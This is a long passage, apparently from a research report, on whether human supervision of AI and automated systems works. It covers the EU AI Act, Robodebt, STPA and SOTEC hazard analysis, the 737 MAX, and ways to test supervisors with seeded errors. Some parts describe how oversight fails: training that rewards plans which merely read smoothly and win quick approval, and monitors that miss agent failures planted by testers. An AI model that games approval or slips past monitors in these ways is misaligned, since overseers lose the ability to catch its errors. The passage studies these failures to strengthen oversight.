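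The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's reactions, including approvals. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer counts her approval as a sign of a good plan, training will favour plans that read smoothly, which are easier to approve without thinking. This could happen without the developer or the system intending it, as long as approval is an unreliable sign of quality. The loop is a hypothesis about how the effects might combine, and the paper reports no experiment of its own.

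The claim covers several processes that develop at different speeds. Fatigue builds up over an hour or a shift and goes away with rest, a habit of relying on the system develops over weeks, and skills may fade over months or years. The evidence the paper cites is mixed in quality. One study measured reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but this might only show that they were doing less of the writing. Reports that developers find supervising agents stultifying come partly from a blog and a Reddit post.

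Much of the research is about people who use automation, which is not quite the same as supervising it. The pilots' results suggest that someone who actively follows what a machine is doing may keep her skills better than someone who merely lets it run. If so, passive supervision causes the loss of skill, and a job that requires the supervisor to think might prevent some of it.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, enforced breaks and sharing long jobs among several people. They also want supervisors to record their own view before seeing the machine's, and want employers to drop targets that reward volume. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly in older kinds of work:

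- **Breaks.** In Mackworth's wartime research, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in detection.
- **Practice without automation.** Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned a monitoring task to manual control for a short period in the middle of a simulated flight. Afterwards, people caught more of the automation's failures than those who had monitored it throughout.
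- **Deciding first.** In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, this kind of forcing only partly cured overreliance.
- **Separation.** The evidence is the Gujarat experiment, where it came with other changes.

The broader claim is about people who supervise AI agents for months, and none of these studies followed such people. In the 1996 experiment, manual practice restored attention within a single session, which provides little evidence about whether practice preserves expertise over years.

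The Polish study gives little support for using practice without AI to prevent deskilling. After the AI arrived, the doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%) without it, and few employers would schedule that much practice. If the fall in detection was real deskilling, this practice did not prevent it. If the fall had another cause, the study is no evidence that doctors need such practice.

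Supervisors who practise on real cases can also harm the people involved. In the Polish figures, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred with the AI than without it in the same period, although that difference could be due to chance. A hospital might do better to have doctors practise on recorded examinations with known results.

The main objection to Mitchell and colleagues is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so today's difficulties will pass. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise and whose effects she has to follow in real time. They add that agents change too quickly for people to adjust to them.

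The reply is partly right. People need feedback to adapt, and while someone who clicks on a useless search result finds out within seconds, a supervisor who approves a subtly faulty output may never find out. Supervisors who do learn of the errors they approved could well become better judges of a system. But people may also learn the wrong lesson from experience, as when a long run of harmless prompts leads someone to approve a dangerous one.

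### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions legal duties for high-risk systems. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

Article 14 applies mainly to providers. They must design the system so that people can effectively supervise it while it is in use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Some measures the provider builds in, and others it identifies for the deployer to carry out. As appropriate and proportionate, the system must come to the deployer in a form that enables the supervisor to:

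- understand its relevant capacities and limits, and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its outputs correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output;
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

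Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs they control for at least six months, and tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

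These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. From 2 December 2027 they will apply to systems in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits, including programs that grade exams. From 2 August 2028 they will also apply to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Programs that read head scans will usually fall into this second group.

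The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say a supervisor needs, including the power to intervene and knowledge of the system. Article 14 requires the provider to help supervisors remain aware of automation bias, but not to show that they resist it. Article 26 sets no limit on how many outputs one person may supervise and no minimum time for each. A court might decide that 12 seconds is not "necessary support", but an employer could not learn that from the text.

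The two articles also do not require an employer to separate the supervisor from those who benefit from approval, or to keep her skills up after her training. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance rules in general describe what supervisors must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

### Green's case against relying on supervisors

Ben Green thinks the problem is more fundamental than missing details. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from various countries. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement.

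He first argues that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Experiments show that people often follow bad advice and override good advice, and that explanations do little to help. Adding a person therefore will not reliably make an unsafe system safe.

Second, he argues that the requirement itself does harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a city wants to use a program that predicts which families will neglect their children, and critics object that it is often wrong. The city can answer that a social worker always makes the final decision. The objection then loses its force, although nobody has shown that social workers notice the program's errors. If a child comes to harm, the social worker can become a moral crumple zone and take the blame.

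Green therefore wants institutions to take on the burden that these policies place on individuals. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and give evidence that the proposed human supervision works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives then reviewed and approved the justification.

A reply to Green is that people do catch unfair or unforeseen cases, and that removing human reviewers would lose this protection. Some of the best evidence comes from the same kind of program as in the example, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who take calls about possible child neglect see an algorithm's risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Call workers were less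 likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault and needed a manager's approval to override some recommendations.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The gap between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9 percentage points with workers making the decisions, and would have been 20 points if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The 20-point figure is hypothetical because the county never intended to follow the algorithm alone. The smaller gap also does not prove that each decision was right.

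These workers had useful information besides the score, such as what the caller had said, so they were much better placed than a developer who sees only the text of a command. The Allegheny studies are therefore evidence against a general claim that people cannot supervise algorithms. But they fit Green's proposal quite well, because he wants an agency to produce this kind of evidence before it relies on its staff.

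### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of both positions, because a Royal Commission investigated it in detail and reported in July 2023. From 2015 to 2019 the government used tax records to look for welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

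Suppose a student receives benefits and earns nothing for half the year, then finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the other half. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had A$13,000 of undeclared income while she was on benefits, although she had reported her income correctly.

Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch could investigate it, for example by contacting the employer. Under the scheme, the person had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find the payslips, the system used the average.

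At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as staff had previously handled in a year. If a proper investigation took two hours, keeping up would have required more than 1,000 full-time staff. According to a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

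Simply putting a supervisor back into the process would not have solved this. In the scheme's first year, before the online system started, staff handled cases themselves and also used averaging. A supervisor told to check whether the computer had divided the income correctly would have found that it had. The rule itself was unlawful, so a person approving each debt would have been approving the use of an unlawful rule. This supports Green's view that an institution should have to justify a system before anyone discusses who will supervise it.

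A justification would have been hard to write, because lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not include this advice.

Robodebt is weaker evidence for Green's claim that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. The government wanted to save money by taking staff out of the process, and it did not promote the scheme mainly by pointing to its human supervisors.

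People noticed the fault early, which also supports the reply to Green. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, repeatedly raised the errors with her managers and wrote to the head of her department. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the decision was not public, and the scheme continued for more than two years. Taylor and Carney had the knowledge and intentions that Sterz and colleagues require, but Carney had causal power only over individual cases and Taylor had none.

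If Australia had had rules like Article 26, the department might have met its duty by giving Taylor training and the authority to cancel individual debts. She would have helped the people whose files reached her, but thousands of letters would still have gone out each week. To stop the letters, the department needed a rule that obliged someone senior to suspend the scheme and answer her objection. Cherns's principle that a group should deal with problems at their source doesn't help when the source is a policy set several levels above the group.

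The Royal Commission recommended that independent experts be able to examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit them. Both ideas are close to Green's. But Australia already had an Ombudsman, who investigated Robodebt in 2017, and the Commission found that the departments had set out to mislead that investigation. An agency that hides a legal problem from Cabinet can also hide it from a review board, so reviewers need to see the original advice and talk to staff such as Taylor rather than rely on the agency's account.

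## Finding hazards in a supervision arrangement

Engineers have traditionally looked for hazards by listing a system's parts, working out how each could fail and estimating how likely that is. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) is a well-known method of this kind. It suits faults such as a sticking valve or a leaking pump, but it can miss accidents in which every part worked as designed. In Robodebt, for example, a search for faulty parts would have found nothing, because the computers averaged people's incomes exactly as the scheme's rules required.

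*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several such accidents, including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. By its account, the lander's software used sensors in the legs to detect touchdown and switch off the engines. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

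In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow so softly, and in such a crosswind, that its wheel switches did not register the ground. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, therefore stayed locked, as they should in flight. The pilots thought the reversers had deployed and increased engine power to stop sooner. This drove the aircraft forward until it hit an embankment. Calling the accident "pilot error" would not explain why the pilots' action had seemed sensible to them.

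### Four steps for a discharge list

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, then for reasons a person or a computer might give them. The method suits supervision because analysts examine people and machines in the same way.

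Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft the list of medicines that each patient takes home. A pharmacist can hold any draft. If she does not hold it within 30 minutes, the hospital's release software sends the list to the patient and his family doctor.

**Losses and hazards.** The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, which here are harm to a patient and a needlessly long hospital stay. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Here, the hazards include a patient going home with a list that is wrong for him and a patient who is ready to leave having no list. A distracted pharmacist is a possible cause, not a hazard, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes analysts overlook others. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as that every patient must leave with a list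 that is right for him.

Next the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what information comes back. Managers set the pharmacist's procedures and staffing. The pharmacist can place or lift a hold. She sees the draft, the patient's allergies and a green tick if the AI system has adjusted the doses for his kidney function. The drawing also records the internal model of the situation that each controller, human or machine, acts on.

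The drawing alone can expose problems. In this hospital nobody tells the pharmacist when a patient has left, so she cannot know whether a hold will still reach him. If two pharmacists share the queue, each can hold any list but cannot see whether the other has checked it.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts now take each command and consider four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the pharmacist's hold, they might write:

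| Type | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The pharmacist does not hold a list with a full dose of a drug that the patient's failing kidneys cannot clear |
| Giving the command | She holds a correct list for a patient who needs a blood thinner that evening, and he goes home without it |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | She holds a wrong list after the patient has left with it |
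| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | She lifts the hold before a doctor has corrected the dose |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, such as a hold. Each entry has to state the situation that makes the action unsafe, because holding a list is only sometimes wrong. The blood-thinner case is easy to overlook because people tend to think of stopping the machine as the safe choice.

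Analysts are not allowed to remove an entry just because a safeguard exists. If someone objects that a nurse would notice the wrong dose, the entry stays, because in the worst case the nurse would not notice. This rule is useful because organisations often treat the supervisor as the safeguard that makes everything else acceptable.

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to its causes. For example, they look for reasons a competent pharmacist would let the full dose through. Suppose the AI system copies the laboratory's results at 6 a.m., and at 11 a.m. a new test shows that the patient's kidneys are failing. At noon the system drafts his list, adjusts the dose to the old result and displays the tick. The pharmacist believes the dose fits his present condition. Her procedure tells her to recalculate doses only when there is no tick, so she lets the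 list through.

The laboratory, the copying program, the AI system and the pharmacist have all followed their instructions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the Mars lander's crash in the same way, from an unsafe command back to a false belief and then to the misleading signal that caused it.

A design requirement would be better than telling the hospital's pharmacists to be more careful about kidneys. Before releasing a list, the software must check for a kidney test result newer than the one the AI system used, and must hold the list if it finds one. An engineer can test this by entering a newer result and seeing whether the list is held. The pharmacist then no longer has to spot a tick based on an old result, which looks just like the other ticks.

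The new automatic hold is also a command, so the analysts have to apply the third step to it. If the laboratory releases a large batch of results at 11 a.m., the software may hold dozens of lists at once and leave the pharmacist with a queue like the one in the San Francisco blackout.

In some scenarios, a correct command has no effect. The pharmacist might place her hold in time, but a nurse may have already printed the draft and given it to the patient. The remedy is to prevent anyone from printing a draft before it is released.

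A case from the University of Graz shows why it helps to check what information people are getting before blaming them. Pilots kept breaking the brake pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not reproduce this, so pilots braked harder and longer. Using stronger pedals or stricter instructors would not have fixed the missing dip that caused the problem.

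Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, in less time. They are advocates of the method, and for details they refer readers to presentations at STPA workshops. In a more convincing test, separate teams would each apply one method to the same system, and outsiders would judge the results.

### Five sources of risk

The pharmacist's false belief was about a tick on a screen. Other hazards begin further away, for example in a hospital that rewards early discharge. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, offers a framework for finding these. He analysed 48 public reports and documents on the Tempe crash and sorted what had gone wrong into 24 patterns under five headings, whose initials give the framework its name, SOTEC:

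- Structural risks come from the way technical and social parts depend on each other.
- Organisational risks come from how people arrange, staff and oversee the work.
- Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do.
- Epistemic risks come from gaps and errors in what people know about the system.
- Cultural risks come from shared values, beliefs and habits.

Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, tried it on a swarm of robots that would store and fetch coats in a public cloakroom. The cloakroom was imaginary, but engineers in Bristol had built 20 of the robots. Winter explained the five headings to three researchers working on the swarm's safety, with the Tempe crash as the example. He then drafted a scenario for each pattern, asked them whether it was plausible and revised it. Each scenario led to a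 proposed requirement:

| Source | Cloakroom scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A robot with a broken camera behaves as if it were carrying a container, so the others give way and the floor clogs up | Detect faults in single robots and stop them from disrupting the swarm |
| Organisational | A lone supervisor misses a fault warning after nine hours on duty | Have rules that protect vigilance, such as shorter shifts or two supervisors |
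| Technological | Software that smooths the robots' movements delays their emergency stops | Do not trade safety for performance |
| Epistemic | The swarm produces data faster than staff can review it, so near misses wait for days | Deploy no faster than staff can review safety data |
| Cultural | Staff keep quiet about dangers because they fear missing targets | Provide anonymous reporting without punishment |

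The researchers recognised 22 of the 24 patterns, and the team renamed the other two to fit a swarm at an early stage of development. This result is modest support for the framework, because people who have just heard a pattern explained will usually find it plausible. It shows that lessons from one car crash can help engineers think about quite different machines, but not that the cloakroom would fail in these ways or that the list is complete. Macrae calls the framework provisional because it rests on a single case.

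### What each method finds

No published study appears to have applied both STPA and SOTEC to the same system, but the two examples in this section allow a rough comparison.

Using SOTEC, analysts would look at factors in the hospital that the analysis of the hold left out. For example, managers might praise wards for early discharges, so the pharmacist gets an angry phone call after every hold. The hospital might never hear about patients who fall ill at home, and so never learn which lists were wrong. STPA can cover these factors too, since managers are controllers who set targets and receive reports. But analysts who draw only the pharmacist and the software will leave them out, while anyone who works through SOTEC's cultural and epistemic headings has to consider them.

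STPA is better at finding danger in a specific action. For example, one of the cloakroom requirements is that the swarm must become inert if its emergency obstacle avoidance is disabled. An STPA team would have to ask when stopping could cause harm. Robots that stopped in front of a fire exit could block it, a danger that an earlier risk analysis of the same swarm had already identified.

The requirements also differ in precision. An engineer can test whether a system follows the rule about newer kidney results, but not whether it follows "Do not trade safety for performance." Winter and colleagues intended many of their requirements as goals for regulators, and such goals can still help someone decide what to inspect.

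The two analyses of the cloakroom swarm are also the closest thing to a comparison of methods on one system. The earlier one, by Abeywickrama and colleagues, was mainly technical and produced numerical requirements, such as that fewer than 10% of the robots should be stationary outside the delivery site at any time. SOTEC added shift lengths, training, reporting and commercial pressure. But the same engineers took part in both and brought the results of the first to the second, so nobody can say what either method would have found alone.

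A hospital could sensibly use SOTEC's headings to decide whom to include in the drawing, and then use STPA to examine their commands.

### The assumption about 737 MAX pilots

In both methods, analysts investigate how the supervisor behaves. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX shows what can happen when designers rely on assumptions about that behaviour instead.

The aircraft had an automatic system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when either of two sensors showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the high reading continued. To stop these movements permanently, they had to disconnect the tail's electric motor with separate cutout switches.

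According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing made four assumptions about an unwanted movement of this kind:

- Pilots would readily recognise it and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls.
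- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Partly because of them, Boeing rated the hazard "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how strict the requirements were for design, procedures and training.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator. It made the tail move as MCAS would, so the pilots felt the control column grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, which could trigger MCAS. In a real aircraft, the same fault also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing the response to the tail's movement, whatever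 the cause.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both aircraft a sensor gave a false reading, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 of these movements in about six minutes before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew seem to have used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor that MCAS operated, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. Shortly before impact the motor appears to have been reconnected, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

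The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. The system made several automatic movements before the captain used the cutout switches, and the crew completed the flight. The three crews that faced the fault responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumptions.

A list of component failures would have included the sensor, which did fail. But the test missed that one fault could both start the dangerous movement and set off warnings that suggested other problems. The pharmacist could face a similar combination. If the hospital tests her with one wrong list on an otherwise quiet screen, it learns little about how she would respond when a laboratory fault produces both the wrong list and 40 warnings.

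In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reconsider the 737 MAX assessments in which the company had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to consider every alert they might see at the time. Where necessary, Boeing should change the design, procedures or training to allow for pilots who respond differently. The NTSB wanted the same for other US airliners and asked the FAA to inform foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then require manufacturers to use them. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first when many alerts sound together, and later to require such systems.

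In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had already called the existing methods for assessing human error not "very satisfactory".

The NTSB's report establishes that Boeing had never tested the situation the accident crews were in. It cannot establish why each crew acted as it did, because the NTSB relied on preliminary findings and, as it stressed in its press release, had not analysed the pilots' actions.

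STPA would not necessarily have prevented this. Its rules would have kept "the crew does not disconnect the motor" on the list, no matter how well trained the crew was. But someone on the team would still have had to work out what else a false sensor reading does in the cockpit.

### Dependence on the analysts

The team will also find the kidney scenario only if someone on it knows that the AI system copies laboratory results at 6 a.m. A team of pharmacists might not know this, and a team of programmers might not know which drugs are dangerous for failing kidneys. Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action provably complete, meaning that every unsafe action fits one of them, but the analysts may still not think of every situation.

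The fourth step is particularly open-ended. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal procedure, partly because newcomers "may get stuck" and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. It is still uncertain how much two competent teams' analyses of the same system would differ.

Winter and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. Their scenarios reflect the engineers' own experience, and they note that all the engineers were able-bodied. That matters in a cloakroom where small robots move around visitors who may be blind or use a wheelchair.

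Neither method gives probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people, unlike worn metal, do not fail at random, so their failure rates mean little. They also mention an aircraft battery that its manufacturer expected to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Winter and colleagues also prefer to ask whether a scenario is plausible rather than how probable it is.

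It is possible to measure how often people miss things. Anthropic measured this for dangerous commands, and researchers have measured many other such rates, although these vary with the conditions. The objection to false precision is sound, but it goes too far if it means that nobody can take such measurements. A hospital with 40 scenarios and money to address only five has to choose among them. STPA links each scenario to a loss, so the hospital can rank them by severity, but it will also want to know which are common.

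A scenario at least shows what to count. If 60 patients go home each day and 2% of them have a new kidney test between 6 a.m. and discharge, the old result is out of date for 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 patients a day. Only some of those patients would need a different dose, but the hospital can check the 1.2 figure against its own records.

### Systems that change after the analysis

A hazard analysis describes a system as it was when the analysts examined it. An update could make the AI system follow a new dosing guideline without changing the screen, and a system that learns from the pharmacist's decisions may change without any update. The pharmacist changes too, and after a year of good lists she may spend half as long looking at each one.

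Leveson and Thomas's list of the causes of unsafe actions in STPA includes a way of making decisions that becomes inadequate over time. Analysts can therefore note that the system may change, but they cannot examine behaviour it has not yet acquired. In practice, they can record the assumptions behind the analysis, decide what evidence would show that each one no longer holds, and repeat the affected steps after every significant update. For the discharge lists, one assumption is that the tick refers to a test in the hospital's own records.

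Researchers have begun to apply STPA to recent AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to a published safety argument for keeping an AI system under control, and reports that the method can identify causes of hazards that less structured analysis may miss.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis, and then applies STPA to the tool itself. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its answers and the engineer on call. Several hazards involve unnoticed changes. The rules that guide the model might differ between runs, or two parts of an analysis might come from different versions of the model. The tool might also email a report with unresolved errors, or somebody might tamper with the system description to steer the result.

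STPA takes a lot of expert time, which discourages people from repeating it. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using language models to help engineers write the unsafe actions and loss scenarios. If this made the work much faster, a hospital could repeat the analysis after each update. But someone would have to check the model's analysis, and would find it much easier to strike out a silly scenario than to notice that the model had left out the one about the 6 a.m. copy.

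## Measuring whether supervision works

A hazard analysis identifies ways a hospital's pharmacist might let a wrong medicine list through, but it doesn't show whether her checks make patients safer. To find out, the hospital has to compare three arrangements: the AI system drafts lists that nobody checks, the pharmacist checks the system's drafts, or pharmacists write the lists themselves.

Suppose that 300 of every 10,000 lists would contain a harmful error if the system worked alone, 180 do when a pharmacist checks the drafts, and 120 do when pharmacists write every list. Supervision prevents harmful errors in 120 lists, but the supervised system still produces 60 more lists with harmful errors than pharmacists do on their own. A hospital that compares only the first two figures will miss that patients were safer before it bought the system. The hospital might still accept the extra errors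 if pharmacists can use the time they save to prevent worse ones elsewhere.

The hospital can measure how the system would perform unsupervised without sending unchecked lists to patients. It can keep each draft alongside the list the pharmacist released, and ask independent experts to judge both without knowing which is which. To measure pharmacists working alone, it can assign a random share of patients to pharmacists who never see a draft. The experts should also count any errors the supervising pharmacist introduces, since Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to reduce the risks from human intervention as well as those from AI.

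### What approval and override rates leave out

Organisations more often report that a person reviews the outputs, or how many the reviewer approves, than whether the review works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it.

An override rate doesn't show whether the overridden outputs were wrong. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of them wrong, and two supervisors each reverse 50. Both have an override rate of 5%, the same as the system's error rate. One reverses 40 wrong decisions and 10 right ones, which leaves 10 of the original errors and adds 10 new ones, for a total of 20. The other reverses decisions at random, so she corrects two or three errors and introduces 47 or 48. That leaves about 95 errors, nearly twice as many as the system made by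 itself.

An override rate of zero is easier to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it, even if the written procedure requires review. This holds as long as the person has seen enough outputs to have encountered some of the errors.

Supervisors' confidence is also a poor measure of whether supervision works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

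*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Apollo Research has planted failures in records of real agent activity to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic monitors miss, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who receive the monitors' warnings. (Anthropic's experiment with one dangerous command tested people answering an agent's prompts, which is a different job.) The paper recommends measuring how often the whole process, from monitoring to human response, catches a problem. If monitors cover 90% of an agent's activity and flag 80% of the problems in it, and people act on 70% of those flags, the process catches about 50% of problems (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7), even though each step succeeds at least 70% of the time.

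### Planting threats in X-ray images

A seeded error is a known fault that an organisation places among real outputs to see whether the supervisor catches it. Airports have used the method for years under the name threat image projection. As a bag passes through the X-ray machine, software merges a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb with the picture of the bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the software added the item. If it did, she inspects the picture again without the item; otherwise, a colleague searches the bag or tests it for explosives.

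The hit rate is the share of fictional items that the screener reports. Measuring the false-alarm rate requires pictures known to be harmless. Some systems can supply these because they show complete, pre-recorded bags instead of adding an item to a passenger's bag. In other workplaces, someone can check the real outputs a supervisor refused. If she refuses 34 of 1,700 real outputs and a second check finds that 30 of the 34 were fine, her false-alarm rate is about 30 ÷ 1,700 = 1.8%. The organisation can use both rates to calculate her sensitivity and criterion.

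A hit rate alone can be very misleading. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations, and 96% when they came with the most detailed account of how an assistant had supposedly verified them. That model would have scored almost perfectly on a test made up only of planted errors. The length of the account hardly affected the two most advanced models.

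### How many seeds a test needs

If a supervisor catches 10 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of her hit rate is 20%. The uncertainty comes from the standard error:

√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) = 0.057

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 9% to 31%. Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 11% to 33%. She may therefore miss anywhere from two thirds to nearly nine tenths of such errors. If a colleague catches 16 of 50, the difference could easily be due to chance.

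Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way takes 1.96² × 0.16 ÷ 0.05², or about 246 seeds. A supervisor who sees 50 outputs a day, one of them seeded, would need about a year of work to see that many. A team of 25 would need ten working days, so the result would be available before the next update replaced the system. That result would apply to the team as a whole, and its margin would be somewhat wider if the members differ a lot.

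Comparing individuals is harder. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fictional threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for comparing groups, took 93 images per screener in the first half-year and 189 in the last, because by then most screeners were finding nearly every threat and their scores differed little.

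The same study tested whether screeners' scores on fictional threats predict how well they find real prohibited items. In nearly 1,200 covert tests, people tried to get such items past the screeners, who found 79% of them. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding an item, which corresponds to a detection rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%. The scores therefore measure a relevant skill. But screeners found more of the fictional items than the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that someone would catch 90% of real threats.

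One reason may be that some fictional threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun in plain view on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray but only 8% for bags. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that threats at odd angles to everything around them were easier to spot. It estimated that without this flaw, the miss rate at the airport would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

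Choosing the wrong kinds of error could distort a test more than poor images do. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. In the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Similarly, a hospital that tests its pharmacist only with planted wrong doses would not learn whether the pharmacist notices a missing medicine.

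### Seeds change the behaviour they measure

Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, but the airport in Buser and colleagues' study aimed to put a fictional threat in 2.9% of bags. This makes threats seem more common, and people are more likely to find things they expect to see.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments in which people searched for letters on a screen. In one experiment, the researchers added known targets to the search, 80% of them one letter and 20% another. Detection of real targets rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter seen more often. For the other letter, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

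This side effect is good for passengers but complicates the measurement. If an airport seeds threats for a month and then stops, its screeners will probably miss more afterwards than the test suggested. The benefit may also be limited to faults that resemble the seeded ones. Other safeguards may work as well as seeding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

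*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and confirmed that rarity mainly shifts the criterion. The shift was larger when people got feedback after every trial, presumably because the feedback repeatedly confirmed that nothing was there. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the literature may exaggerate the effect. Still, the finding suggests that a supervisor should hear about the seeds she missed but does not need confirmation each time she approves something harmless.

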